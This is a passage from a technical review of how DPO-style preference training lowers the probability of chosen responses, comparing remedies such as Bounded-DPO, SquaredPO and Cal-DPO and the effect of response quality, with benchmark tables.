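| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate stopped the fall in the log-probability of chosen responses and almost stopped it for unrelated ones. IPO reached the same gap with only a slight fall for chosen responses, so much of the improvement over DPO may come from ending training at a smaller gap. But a smaller gap isn't always enough, since DPO after Ren and Sutherland's extended SFT ended with a gap of 8.86 and the chosen responses still lost 12.20 nats.

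DPO-Shift barely helped in this test, whereas Yang and colleagues found a large change in perplexity. The models, data and training lengths differ, so neither result is a reliable guide to a new setting. Some models need no remedy. When LLaMA-7B was trained with DPO on the same data, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by only 0.06 nats.

The evidence that the gate improves answers is weak. Two GPT judges preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so the 32 results aren't independent, and each win rate has a standard error of about 9 points.

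Cho and colleagues limit the push in another way with Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. They prove that, for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its log-probability can fall by no more than 0.7 nats. However, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1, which would mean the model had memorised it.

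### Changing the divergence

The remedies so far modify the finished DPO loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* goes back to the derivation and replaces the KL penalty with

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. For other choices, the implicit reward becomes $\beta f'(t)$, and the rest of the derivation still works if $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

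The paper proves that the same loss also results from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the training data. Under that objective, the penalty on each training response is lowest where $f$ is lowest. For KL, this is at $t = 1/e$, when the response has lost 63% of its probability. To avoid this, $f$ must reach its minimum at 1 or above, though that may not be sufficient.

The paper's choice is $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which gives the implicit reward $\beta\,(\log t)/t$. The researchers call the resulting method SquaredPO and compared it with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Reddit summaries and β = 0.01. GPT-4 judged the trained models against the starting model:

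| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but even its best result is barely distinguishable from the starting model's. Chosen responses still became less probable, but less so than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that had lost probability after the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

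The formula suggests a reason for this stability. When a rejected response loses 5 nats, its reward under SquaredPO at β = 0.01 is −7.4, which DPO would reach only after a fall of 742 nats. SquaredPO's gradient can therefore shrink after small changes, much as DPO's would with a far larger β. The comparison used the same β for both methods, so it doesn't show whether the new divergence works better than just moving the model less. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%) and MT-Bench.

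### Reasoning and open-ended answers

If displacement does more harm in mathematics than in conversation, as Razin and colleagues suggest, preventing it should help more in mathematics. The tests in *Cal-DPO* allow a rough comparison. The GSM8K column gives accuracy on school mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback. The other columns give win rates for Pythia 2.8B, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model and with the chosen responses in the dataset. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) also combines a loss on pairs with an SFT loss on the chosen response.

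| Method | GSM8K | TL;DR summaries | HH conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1% | – | – |
| DPO | 21.8% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| DPO with an SFT term | – | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| DPO-Positive | – | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| CPO | 33.1% | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

DPO lowered accuracy in mathematics by 6 points, while the two methods that also raise the chosen response's probability improved accuracy by 5 and 7 points. In the open-ended tasks, adding an SFT term to DPO made the answers worse, and DPO-Positive had little effect. Together with Im and colleagues' results, these findings somewhat support the expectation that keeping chosen responses probable helps more in reasoning than in chat.

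Two results complicate that reading. CPO and Cal-DPO also did better than DPO on the open-ended tasks, so a method can keep chosen responses probable without hurting conversation. SLiC, which limits the margin and has no SFT term in the form tested, scored 33.7% on GSM8K. Limiting the margin may protect mathematical ability about as well as adding a term that keeps chosen responses probable, although IPO, which also limits the margin, scored only 27.1%.

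### The quality of the chosen responses

How much it helps to raise a response's probability depends on how good the response is. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied response quality directly in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT, collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ranked them with a separate reward model. They then ran ordinary DPO on different combinations of these responses.

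| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by only 3. In another test, widening the average quality gap from 1.3 to 4.5 reward points while keeping the chosen responses the same added less than 1 point to the win rate. DPO raised GSM8K accuracy in every row, so the loss of mathematical ability in the Cal-DPO experiment is not a general property of DPO.

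These results may explain why SFT terms have such different effects. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and a strong instruction-tuned model may already write better ones, in which case an SFT term trains it to imitate worse answers. With plain DPO, the model can still learn from the difference between the two responses without making either likely.

Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the best responses alone, using rejected responses that the model generated during training. They prove that, for small β, this form of DPO approximates SFT with a KL penalty. While margins are small, all pairs have nearly equal weight, and equal pushes against a model's own samples cancel on average, which leaves only the push towards the chosen response. In the experiment, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% and SFT 35.8%.

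This equivalence doesn't hold for every dataset. DPO improved Olmo 3, while more SFT on the same chosen responses made it worse. The rejected responses came from a fixed, weaker model, so the updates that made them less likely did not cancel out.

Adding on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained, can also improve an existing dataset. When the chosen responses were of the highest quality, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% and GSM8K accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2%, but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 2 points. When the chosen responses were of low quality, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

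### What developers use

Developers have adopted both kinds of remedy. Cho and colleagues cite NVIDIA's 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B, an open model, as one source of the SFT term. Three more recent open models, Apertus 1.5, Ministral 3 and Phoenix-VL 1.5, used online DPO, which trains on on-policy pairs. The offline stage of Apertus 1.5 uses the same length normalisation as N-DPO.
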